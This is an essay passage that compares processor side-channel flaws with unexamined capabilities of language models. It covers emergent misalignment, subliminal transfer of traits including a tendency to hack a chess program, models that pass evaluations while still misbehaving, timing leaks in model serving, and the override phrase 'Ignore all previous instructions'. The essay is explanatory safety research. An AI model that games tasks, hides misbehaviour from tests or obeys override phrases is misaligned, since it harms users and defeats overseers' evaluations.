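*Hide and Seek with Spectres* (Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A program takes two numbers, a and b. If a is 10, it loads the value at address b; otherwise it skips the load. The contract permits an attacker to see only the addresses in the official sequence.

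| Run | a | b | Permitted observation | Addresses in the cache line that the chip loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | load from 5 | 0–63 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | load from 20 | 0–63 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | jump past the load | 0–63 |
| 4 | 20 | 70 | jump past the load | 64–127 |

Runs 1 and 2 train the predictor to predict the load, so the chip also performs it in runs 3 and 4 and then discards the result. Those two runs are identical under the contract but leave different lines in the cache, which Revizor reports as a violation. The search uses no machine learning. Revizor automatically shortens the program that exposed the leak, and people then work out the cause.

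### What Revizor found and what it missed

In 2021 the researchers tested two Intel processors on ordinary desktop machines. These are the average times Revizor took to rediscover known flaws when the contract permitted no leaks from speculation:

| Flaw | What the chip wrongly uses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre variant 1 | A guess about a branch | 4 min 51 s |
| MDS | Data left in the processor's internal buffers | 5 min 35 s |
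| LVI-Null | A zero in place of the loaded value | 7 min 40 s |
| Spectre variant 4 | An old value that a pending store is about to replace | 73 min 25 s |

The contract in these tests is close to what programmers writing constant-time code had assumed since 2005, the year Prime+Probe appeared. If someone had written the assumption down then and tested it on random programs, they would have had a reasonable chance of finding variant 1. This weakens the argument that the number of possible combinations hid the flaw. Oleksenko and colleagues point out that such leaks appear in many different programs, and a search needs to hit only one.

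The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers of 2005. Revizor's designers already knew about Spectre when they decided to include branches, keep memory accesses close together and run many inputs in a row. In 2005, researchers would have had to think of all this without knowing what they were looking for.

Revizor also found that speculative stores could change the cache on one of the chips, although the designers of several published defences had assumed they could not. But it missed a new form of variant 4, which an anonymous reviewer found by rerunning one of the researchers' experiments. The first version of Revizor couldn't test for Meltdown because it didn't handle page faults.

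A clean result also did not guarantee that a chip was free of leaks. Revizor tested arithmetic, memory accesses and division for 24 hours on an Intel Skylake chip with the patch for variant 4 switched on, and found no violation. Two years later, a faster version found a leak in the division instructions of another Skylake chip.

Oleksenko and colleagues estimated that fewer than 0.5 percent of random combinations of program and input could reveal a speculative leak. They sped up testing by filtering out most of the rest early, which let them complete 130 million test runs in 16 hours instead of more than two months.

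The division leak involves Intel's largest division instruction, which takes a 128-bit number split across two registers. If the upper half hasn't arrived yet, the processor temporarily treats it as zero. It then briefly calculates 2⁶⁴ ÷ 4 as 0 instead of 2⁶², and a later load can reveal the difference. The researchers believed this was the first documented case of a commercial processor guessing a value. They found a second new leak on all four chips they tested, three from Intel and one from AMD. An instruction that compares two strings can continue past their end if the length hasn't arrived, and the cache then reveals whether the data beyond the end matched.

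Early versions of Revizor ran everything in the kernel, so they could not test the barriers between programs. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues extended Revizor to virtual machines and user programs in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (2025), and used it to test three Intel and three AMD processors. They ran almost 30 million programs over 88 machine-days and found four new leaks, with only two false alarms.

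The most serious leak was on an AMD Zen 4 chip, where a virtual machine could read, one bit at a time, anything another virtual machine on the same processor had left in the cache. On the same chip, an ordinary program could read values from roughly the last 32 stores, including the kernel's. The other two leaks exposed only harmless settings, but they contradicted AMD's published claim that its processors were immune to this type of flaw.

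That works out at 22 machine-days for each new leak, which is little computing time for a chip maker or a cloud company. The skilled labour was probably the larger burden. The researchers wrote more than 3,500 lines of kernel code just to run the tests safely, and they inspected every violation by hand. The campaign found new leaks more than six years after Spectre, on processors that many other people had studied, so the search for such flaws was evidently far from complete.

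The same tests are useful for checking repairs. Linux developers nearly adopted a patch for an earlier division leak. The patch did not work, according to Oleksenko and colleagues, and only a review by other security researchers stopped its adoption. Revizor detected the failure automatically.

### From a list of proposals to Apple's processors

In *Opening Pandora's Box*, Sanchez Vicarte, Shome and colleagues (2021) studied optimisations that architects had proposed for future processors and worked out what private data each would leak. One of these optimisations was the data memory-dependent prefetcher.

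An ordinary prefetcher looks at the addresses a program has used and fetches the data it will probably need next. This fails when a program works through a list of pointers, which are stored memory addresses, because the locations they refer to follow no regular pattern. A data memory-dependent prefetcher reads the pointers and fetches the data at those locations. It therefore uses data as addresses, which programmers writing constant-time code take great care to avoid, and it does this without any instruction in the program telling it to.

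The researchers had been looking for a real example for some time. According to their website, prefetchers.info, they turned to Apple's A14 and M1 processors after reading an article on the hardware site AnandTech suggesting that Apple's designs might follow pointers in this way. Both chips went on sale in late 2020, before the 2021 study appeared. In *Augury*, made public in April 2022, Sanchez Vicarte, Flanders and colleagues confirmed that the prefetcher existed and used it to leak pointers that the processor core had never read, even speculatively. Four of the seven people who wrote the 2021 study also worked on this attack.

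The danger looked small at first. AppleInsider's headline was "Researchers find flaw in Apple Silicon chips, but it's not 'that bad'". In March 2024, a team that included several of the same researchers published GoFetch, which showed that the prefetcher reacts to almost any cached value that resembles a pointer, in any program. The attacker sends an encryption program inputs chosen so that a value in the middle of the calculation looks like a pointer only if a guess about the key is right. If the prefetcher then fetches the corresponding line, the attacker knows the guess was correct. GoFetch recovered keys from constant-time code this way. Researchers had known about the suspicious component for almost two years before they found its most damaging use.

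In January 2025 another team, which included two of the authors of *Spectre Attacks*, published SLAP and FLOP. These attacks exploit two further guesses in Apple's chips:

- Since the A15 and M2, the processor has guessed the address of a load when earlier addresses rose in regular steps. In SLAP, the attacker sets up such a sequence so that the next guess lands on a secret.
- Since the A17 Pro and M3, the processor has guessed the value of a load that keeps returning the same result. In FLOP, the attacker changes the value after training, and transient instructions continue with the old one. This can carry them past a safety check.

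Both attacks read private data from other websites in Apple's Safari browser, and FLOP also worked in Chrome. They have the same five parts as Spectre, except that the processor guesses about data instead of a branch.

The 2021 study also included a warning about value prediction, but Apple sold a chip that used it two years later. It isn't publicly known whether Apple's designers had read the study, thought their version was safe, or accepted the risk to gain speed.

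### How long the newer flaws stayed hidden

The table gives the earliest known sale of an affected chip. The third column shows when the researchers reported the flaw to the manufacturer, or the publication date for the division leak and the prefetcher. AMD's list of products affected by the leak between virtual machines includes the Zen 3 generation, so the delay for that leak starts at the earliest known sale of a Zen 3 chip.

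| Feature or flaw | On sale | Reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's speculation past branches | November 1995 | June 2017 | 21½ years |
| Intel's guess in division | 2015 | January 2023 | about 7 years, 5 of them after Spectre |
| Apple's pointer-following prefetcher | October 2020 | April 2022 | 1½ years |
| AMD's leak between virtual machines | November 2020 | June 2024 | 3½ years |
| Apple's guess about addresses | September 2021 | May 2024 | 2⅔ years |
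| Apple's guess about values | September 2023 | September 2024 | 1 year |

The delays are much shorter after 2018, which supports the view that researchers had mainly lacked a reason to look. Outsiders also worked out in detail how the predictors in Apple's closed chips behaved.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks in the table. A flaw in a chip from 2023 cannot yet have stayed hidden for ten years, and the table leaves out undiscovered flaws. The table is also biased in the other direction, because manufacturers rarely announce the flaws they catch before a chip goes on sale. But in each case in the table, outside researchers found the problem only after customers had bought the hardware.

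### What the search does not cover

In its usual configuration, Revizor could not have found Apple's prefetcher flaw, even on a supported chip, because it switches prefetchers off to reduce noise. A contract that permits only addresses to leak was adequate for detecting the flaw, since a prefetcher that reveals stored values would violate it.

The searches had other, similar gaps. The 2021 version monitored only the innermost data cache, so it would have missed any leak that did not appear there. The 2025 campaign did not test whether one program can train another's branch predictions, which is the basis of Spectre variant 2. It also did not test memory shared by two programs.

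Designers of defences have been caught out by the same kind of omission. After Spectre, several groups proposed processors that hide the cache lines fetched by speculative loads until the guess proves correct. They chose not to deal with small differences in timing. Behnia, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Speculative Interference Attacks*, showed that this was enough to defeat them:

1. On a wrong path, the processor loads a secret, and the instructions that follow use more or less of some shared part of the chip depending on its value.
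2. This delays an older instruction that belongs to the official sequence.
3. The delay changes the order of two official loads.
4. The cache keeps track of the order in which lines arrived, so the attacker can recover the secret from it.

The defence never hides the official loads, because they are not speculative. Behnia's team, which included several Intel engineers, demonstrated three versions of the interference on a real machine.

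Outsiders also cannot tell how much of a closed chip their tests have exercised. A manufacturer can do better because it has the design's source code. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes a way to check a contract on that code before the chip is manufactured. As of 2023, according to Oleksenko and colleagues, tools that analyse the design had succeeded mainly on small open-source processors, which are far simpler than the chips in phones and servers.

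Researchers without access to a chip's design may be unable to explain what they find. When the 2025 team described the leak between AMD virtual machines, they did not yet know its cause and suspected that simpler ways to trigger it might exist. On an older AMD chip, they also recorded violations that they could not explain and that AMD could not reproduce on an equivalent machine.

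## What an unexamined capability is in a trained model

Engineers design every circuit in a processor, even if nobody foresees how all the circuits will act together. The developers of a language model decide much less. They choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Nobody writes down what each weight is for. Users control the finished model through a prompt, the text it receives before it answers, and developers can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers find out what a model can do by running evaluations, which means giving it questions or tasks and scoring the results.

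### The definition and its neighbours

An unexamined capability is something a system can do that none of its tests or specifications has addressed. The term describes people's knowledge as much as the system. Once someone publishes a test for the capability, it is no longer unexamined, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The table compares it with three similar situations.

| Situation | Can the system do it now? | Does anyone know? | What do tests show? |
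|---|---|---|---|
| Unexamined | Yes | No | Nothing, because no test addresses it |
| Known but unmeasured | Yes | Yes | Nothing yet |
| Deliberately concealed | Yes | Whoever hides it | A misleading result |
| Absent but teachable | No | Not applicable | A genuine failure |

A chatbot's ability to translate Welsh is known but unmeasured if people use it every day and nobody has checked its accuracy. A developer conceals a capability by training a model to respond to a secret phrase and leaving the phrase out of the published tests.

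The last row is the hardest to separate from the first. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity while it runs. By the paper's definition, a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline, and small changes in wording do not matter. So whether a model counts as having a capability depends on which prompts the tester includes.

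Whether a model looks capable also depends on the number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them, with one threshold for practically impossible tasks and another for reliably solvable ones. Many tasks fall between the two. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts will usually look incapable in a test with ten attempts per question, but it has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

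Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that people use to bring out what a model can do. Further training complicates the definition because it can teach a skill as well as reveal one.

### A phrase that raised arithmetic scores

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed how much a score can depend on the prompt. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling. After each question they added "Let's think step by step", and the model continued with a line of reasoning. They then sent back the question and the reasoning with a second phrase that asked for the answer. In the comparison runs they asked for the answer straight away. They used the same first phrase for every task and gave no worked examples.

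| Task | Percent correct without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| SingleEq (simple arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 |
| AddSub (addition and subtraction) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The phrase helped where a problem needed several steps and did little or nothing elsewhere. Some apparent gains came from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 12.7 to 54.8 percent, but with a plainer request for the answer, the model scored 54.3 percent without any reasoning. On MultiArith, the gain remained with the plainer request, as accuracy rose from 22.7 percent without reasoning to 79.3 percent with it.

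Much of the necessary knowledge already existed. In 2021 and early 2022, several groups had used fine-tuning or worked examples to make models write out their reasoning. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google more than tripled the GSM8K score of PaLM, a much larger model, by showing it worked examples, but they did not report how models did without them. In 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell had left the examples out, prompting GPT-3 with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". The contribution of Kojima's team was to try one such phrase on 12 standard sets of problems and measure the gain. With eight worked examples, text-davinci-002 scored higher still, 93.0 percent on MultiArith, so Kojima's team had measured a simpler way to bring out an ability that others had already demonstrated.

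OpenAI had released text-davinci-002 only a few months earlier, and Wei's paper was about four months old. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that found a longer instruction that worked better than the phrase. It began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and raised the two arithmetic scores to 82.0 and 43.0 percent.

This case only partly fits the definition. Researchers had tested GPT-3's arithmetic many times, so a strict reader could say that they had examined the ability and underestimated it. But a test result applies only to the way the model was asked. The 17.7 percent score was accurate, but it did not show how well the model would do if the prompt made it reason first. Readers of Reynolds and McDonell had reason to expect a better score from such a prompt, so the ability was closer to known but unmeasured than to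 unexamined.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a surprising effect of fine-tuning, which they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes gave harmful answers, such as advice to use violence to make money quickly. In the usual test, a second model scores the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a requirement that excludes gibberish.

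Researchers had known since 2023 that a little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and the coding tasks came from a 2024 study of hidden triggers by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Asking the fine-tuned model about other subjects was new. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team found the effect by accident. By then, GPT-4o had been available to the public for nine months.

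OpenAI researchers soon reproduced it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

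The team also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning. It became misaligned too, although it received only a score for each answer and saw no examples of bad ones. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggested that the training was drawing on something already in the model. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

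Li and colleagues dispute the persona account. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the model's internal activity before fine-tuning lay from the average for the training data. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates the relationship because it comes from the layer of each model where the prediction worked best, though many other layers showed the same pattern. They found no such trend when they used a prompt to produce an evil persona. They also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content, and misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average.

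On the other side, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports locating a persona in the model's activity before any harmful fine-tuning and then testing its effect by intervention. The dispute is unsettled, but both accounts trace the effect to structure already in the model before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activity before the narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. In principle, someone could have made that prediction in advance, but only if they had suspected that the effects of the training would spread beyond its narrow task.

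The size of the effect varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight downloadable models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the subject of the training data. If fine-tuning raises the rate of a behaviour from r to r′, their measure of the change is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

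A rise from 40 to 70 percent therefore counts as 0.5, half of the possible increase. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Ministral model also lost 6.7 points on ordinary ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be plain mistakes. On the Qwen model, the fine-tuning method reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers, which may explain its near-zero average. Each average also comes from a single training run per dataset.

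The same study shows that the standard test, Betley's eight questions, can miss changes caused by fine-tuning. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised the measure for discrimination by 0.18.

Repairs can mislead in a similar way. Wang's team restored their insecure-code model with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a smaller model trained on risky financial advice recover even faster, after about 40 examples. At first the recovered model seemed to resist further bad training. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) lists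 three common remedies that can leave a model passing the standard evaluation but still misbehaving when a prompt contains cues from its training. Nobody hid the remaining behaviour on purpose, so it belongs with the unexamined capabilities in the first row of the table.

Whether emergent misalignment is an unexamined capability depends on what counts as the system. Developers knew that the original GPT-4o could write harmful text if someone found the right prompt, but it did not give such answers to ordinary questions. If the system is one fixed set of weights, the researchers taught it the new behaviour, though unintentionally. If the system includes the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold with the model, a customer could make the model broadly harmful with a narrow set of examples, and no earlier test had addressed that. The second definition is more useful because customers were able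 to do this.

### Traits in number sequences

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything related to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often.

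OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning that the original team used for its main experiments, so outsiders have to work with downloadable models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 lists of numbers per trait. In a test with politicians, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model. An automatic classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones. But for three animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured the animal made the student choose it less often. Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral8B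 showed almost none.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training two thin tables of numbers, whose product is added to those weights. For a 4,000 by 4,000 block of weights, LoRA of rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is strongest at a middle rank, which varies by animal, and disappears when they train all the weights.

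The system prompt matters as well. In one of their experiments, a student named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent of answers when the test used the training system prompt, and in 12.9 percent when the system prompt was empty. An evaluation that used only an empty system prompt would have missed most of the change.

The best explanation so far for subliminal learning is a steering vector. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, calculated the average difference between the teacher's internal activity with the trait in its system prompt and without it. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Steering also predicted which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried in Qwen, neither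 steering nor subliminal learning produced the preference. The vector affects a model's numbers in ways specific to that model, which explains why a different model usually doesn't pick up the trait.

A single vector does not explain everything, though. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skills can pass between models this way, and its two main experiments distinguish an absent skill from a weak one.

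1. The absent skill was to predict the output of a small neural network with random weights, a function that cannot have appeared in any training text. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student saw only the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, with all digits removed, yet it explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's output. The teacher explained 92 percent, and a simple linear formula 27 percent. Before training, only 0.1 percent of the student model's answers even had the right format.
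2. The weak skill was counting letters in a list of words. The model started at 27.3 percent accuracy and reached 59.8 percent after training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions. In an earlier version of the experiment, a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers stayed at 26.6 percent.

The first result held only when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A student trained on the text alone learned only the format.

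It also causes a problem for the definition of a latent capability in *The Master Key Hypothesis*. The researchers used the task to calculate a steering vector for the unmodified model. With this vector, the model predicted the random network about as well as the student did on inputs similar to the examples used to fit it, but much worse on unfamiliar ones. The definition would call this skill latent because steering brought it out, but the model cannot have had this arbitrary function in its weights. A vector fitted to thousands of examples adds information from those examples, so it is better to count it as teaching. A short phrase such as Kojima's cannot carry that much information, so the case for a latent ability is much stronger there.

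Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a tendency to cheat between models. They steered a teacher model to hack a chess program and trained students on lists of numbers it generated. The students attempted a hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trait passed to a student only through the scores a judging model gave the student's answers, although many of the 48 combinations tested did not establish transfer.

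Distillation, the training of one model on another's output, was eleven years old when Cloud's team published. Earlier in 2025, the work on emergent misalignment had included number lists from a model prompted to be malicious, but those lists contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Cloud's team took the new steps of filtering out such clues and then testing the student for a trait that the data never mentioned. The oldest OpenAI model in which the team found the effect had been on sale for 14 months. As with emergent misalignment, the unexamined capability belongs to a model together with a training procedure. Neither inspecting the teacher's numbers nor testing the student before training would have revealed it.

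### Timing leaks in model-serving software

A company that runs a model for many customers adds software to make it faster. Some of this software leaks information, repeating the history of the processor almost exactly. The model's weights do not contribute to these leaks.

Speculative decoding is the closest parallel to speculative execution. A large model normally produces one token per pass, and each pass is slow. To speed this up, a small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first mistake and discards the rest. In the standard version, the text arrives sooner and is as good as the large model would produce alone. However, the number of tokens per pass depends on how predictable the text is. Anyone who can measure the gaps between pieces of the answer, or the sizes of the network packets that carry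 them, learns something about the content even if the connection is encrypted.

*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* demonstrated such a leak in October 2024. Its attacks included questions designed so that the draft model would fail where the large model succeeded. In November, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues tried to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent (*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, 2024). Random guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time. With little randomness in the model's output, they were right in 77.6 to 100 percent of cases, depending on which of four speculation methods the server used. With more randomness, the range was 24 to 99.6 percent. Some servers draw their speculative guesses from a store of documents, and the team could extract confidential text from such a store at more than 25 tokens per second.

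Prompt caching leaks information in a simpler way. A model has to process the whole prompt before it answers, but if a new prompt starts with the same text as a recent one, the server can reuse the earlier work and the answer begins sooner. If customers share the cache, one customer can infer from a fast reply that another has recently sent the same opening. *Time Will Tell* (2024) describes an attack that recovered system prompts this way by extending a guess piece by piece, much as the TENEX attacker found a password one character at a time. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (February 2025) detected caches shared between customers at seven commercial services.

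The leaks from speculative decoding and prompt caching reproduce the side channels that came before Spectre, but not all five parts of a transient execution attack. In speculative decoding, the attacker measures the delay that a wrong guess causes, as Acıiçmez's team did with branch predictors in 2006, and the discarded tokens do not themselves fetch a secret. Attacks on prompt caching resemble the cache attacks of 2005.

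Everything needed to find these leaks was public. Timing attacks dated from 1996, and any engineer who knew how the optimisations worked could have predicted that response times would depend on private text. The new step was measuring this on a language-model service. Companies rarely announce when they turn on such features, so the time between deployment and the first published attack can only be estimated from publication dates. Researchers presented speculative decoding at a major conference in July 2023, and the first of these attacks on it appeared 15 months later. If companies adopted the technique only after that presentation, it was in use for at most 15 months before someone published the leak.

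Operators can also repair these leaks without retraining the model. Wei's team tested padding every packet to the same size and sending tokens in larger groups. An operator can also give each customer a separate cache or turn the optimisation off, at some loss of speed. These measures do not remove every timing leak. *Time Will Tell* introduces an attack that aims to reveal the number of tokens in an answer. That number affects the total time even on a server without either optimisation, because the model still produces its answer one token at a time.

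## What the processor case implies about trained models

The history of Spectre can also support an argument about the models themselves, apart from the software that serves them:

1. Tests check behaviour that somebody has specified.
2. A complex system also behaves in ways that no specification covers.
3. Well-understood features can combine into an ability that nobody has checked.
4. A long period in which nobody finds a flaw is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

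Several authors have made related comparisons. Nasr and colleagues (2023) found that surprisingly simple prompts could defeat a model's safeguards. They compare such weaknesses to software vulnerabilities that lie dormant, "sometimes for decades" (quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) draws six analogies between computer security and language models, with examples such as memory errors, internet routing and malware. *LLM Emergent Abilities and Weird Machines* (Rohlf, 2024) compares a model's unplanned abilities with the unintended machines that attackers assemble from a program's flaws. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on how hackers think, includes speculative execution among such machines and elsewhere mentions AI systems that find ways to score well without doing the intended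 task.

Treating the long delay before Spectre as evidence about what a model might be able to do unnoticed is an inference from the processor history. It appears in none of these comparisons, and each part of it is open to objection.

### Properties that tests leave out

Even a mathematical proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) gives the example of seL4, the small kernel that Ge and colleagues used in their tests. The kernel came with a guarantee of confidentiality, which Spectre violated four years later. The guarantee also required that the timing of a program's work not vary with its secrets. The paper calls such requirements "black swan properties" because nobody recognises them until an attacker exploits their absence.

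Tests of language models concentrate on familiar risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, by how well people understand the risk they address:

| Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Confirmed risks that people actively monitor | 170 |
| Anticipated behaviour that nobody fully understands yet | 33 |
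| Theoretical or documented risks that practitioners do not currently look for | 5 |
| Entirely unforeseen behaviour | 2 |

Before 2018, the cache line left by a cancelled load would have belonged in the third row, because architects had documented it but security testers had ignored it.

Besides benchmarks, developers use red teams, people who try to make a system misbehave, and ordinary users type in things that no tester would think of. These searches cover many more inputs, but someone still has to recognise a failure. The 2026 count places GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, two tools that search for new attacks, in the second row because they look for new versions of risks people already understand. Revizor likewise needed a contract before it could report a violation, and the prefetch team saw a Spectre effect in 2016 but attributed it to something else. So it is more accurate to say that tests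 find what testers can recognise as a failure, whether or not anyone has written a specification.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

For language models, the second step is easy to accept, since their abilities are, as Rohlf puts it, "not so much designed as they are discovered". A critic can reply that this makes the claim nearly empty, because most of what a model can do is unspecified, and most of that, such as writing limericks, is harmless.

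The critic is right that unspecified behaviour is not dangerous by itself. The cache became a problem because people relied on it to keep secrets, something the instruction set had never promised. Developers rely on system prompts in much the same way, but Williams-King and colleagues point out that the model receives the system prompt and the user's text as one sequence, with no strict boundary between them. By their account, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override any system prompt on OpenAI's leading models from September 2022 to July 2024.

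People used the phrase openly, however, so those 22 months were a delay in repairing a known flaw, not a second case of a long-hidden one.

### Harmless parts that leak in combination

*Rain*, a recent paper by Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, describes an attack on cloud computers that combines a flaw from 2018 with a common fragment of code. The attack supports the third step better than the original Spectre does, because engineers had examined both parts and judged them safe.

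The L1TF flaw affects older Intel processors. When an operating system marks a page-table entry as invalid, the processor stops translating the address but still looks for the entry's physical address in the innermost cache, and briefly passes on whatever it finds there. A customer who rents a virtual machine controls that machine's page tables, so they can put any physical address in an entry. Cloud companies responded by emptying the innermost cache before a virtual machine runs and by not letting customers who don't trust each other use the same core at the same time, which left little in the cache to steal even though the flaw remained.

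The fragment is half of Spectre variant 1. It has a bounds check and a load from an array, but no second load to transmit the value. Programmers had left many such fragments in place because they leak nothing by themselves. The attack combines them as follows:

1. One of the attacker's threads asks the host system to run the fragment with an invalid position. The processor speculatively loads a secret into the innermost cache.
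2. A second thread on the same core uses L1TF to read the secret before the host empties the cache.

On Google's cloud, the attack extracted a web server's encryption key from another virtual machine in 15 hours on average. The researchers reported it to Google and Amazon in May 2025, more than seven years after the discovery of L1TF. Google paid them over $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given.

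This was only partly a surprise, because earlier researchers had argued that the combination could work before Hertogh's team showed that it did on a real cloud. "Combining" is also harder to define inside a model. Engineers built and named a processor's features, but nobody can list the features in a set of weights and go through the pairs.

The third step therefore fits a whole product better than a set of weights. A company may sell a model together with a fine-tuning service, tools the model can use, and software that speeds up its replies. Different teams can test these separately and find nothing wrong. Training a model on a narrow set of coding examples through one such fine-tuning service produced broadly harmful behaviour.

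### What finding nothing is worth

People who trust the record of a system can object to the last step that many capable researchers have looked for a long time. Whether their failure to find anything is strong evidence depends on how likely they were to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a flaw exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists becomes

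p′ = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this gives 0.45 / 0.95, or 0.47, so the search barely changes the probability. With d = 0.9, it gives 0.05 / 0.55, or 0.09.

| Probability of a flaw before the search | After a search with d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

The starting probability matters as much as the search. Someone who starts at 0.9 and runs an excellent search ends at 0.47, as does someone who starts at 0.5 and runs a poor one.

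A starting value of 0.5 makes sense only for a particular kind of flaw, because a large program's probability of containing at least one error of any kind is close to 1. No realistic search will lower that probability much. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of professional code. They also describe a 400,000-line NASA program that costs about $30 million a year to maintain at 0.01 errors per thousand lines, or about four errors in total.

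*Security Mindset* also argues for a high starting value, on the grounds that a system will not resist a kind of failure unless somebody designed it to. This describes processors well but is less convincing for models, because training gives them many useful behaviours that nobody designed.

The number of searchers can also mislead. Suppose ten teams each have a 0.1 chance of finding a flaw if it exists. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one team finds it is 0.65, and finding nothing lowers the probability that the flaw exists from 0.5 to 0.26. If all ten look in the same place in the same way, the chance of finding it is still 0.1, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.47. Before 2017 the searches had a good deal in common, because almost everyone assumed that leaks came from instructions the program officially ran.

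### Processors in 2004

For chip makers' own tests in 2004, d was effectively zero because Spectre does not change the results those tests checked, so running more of them would not have helped find it.

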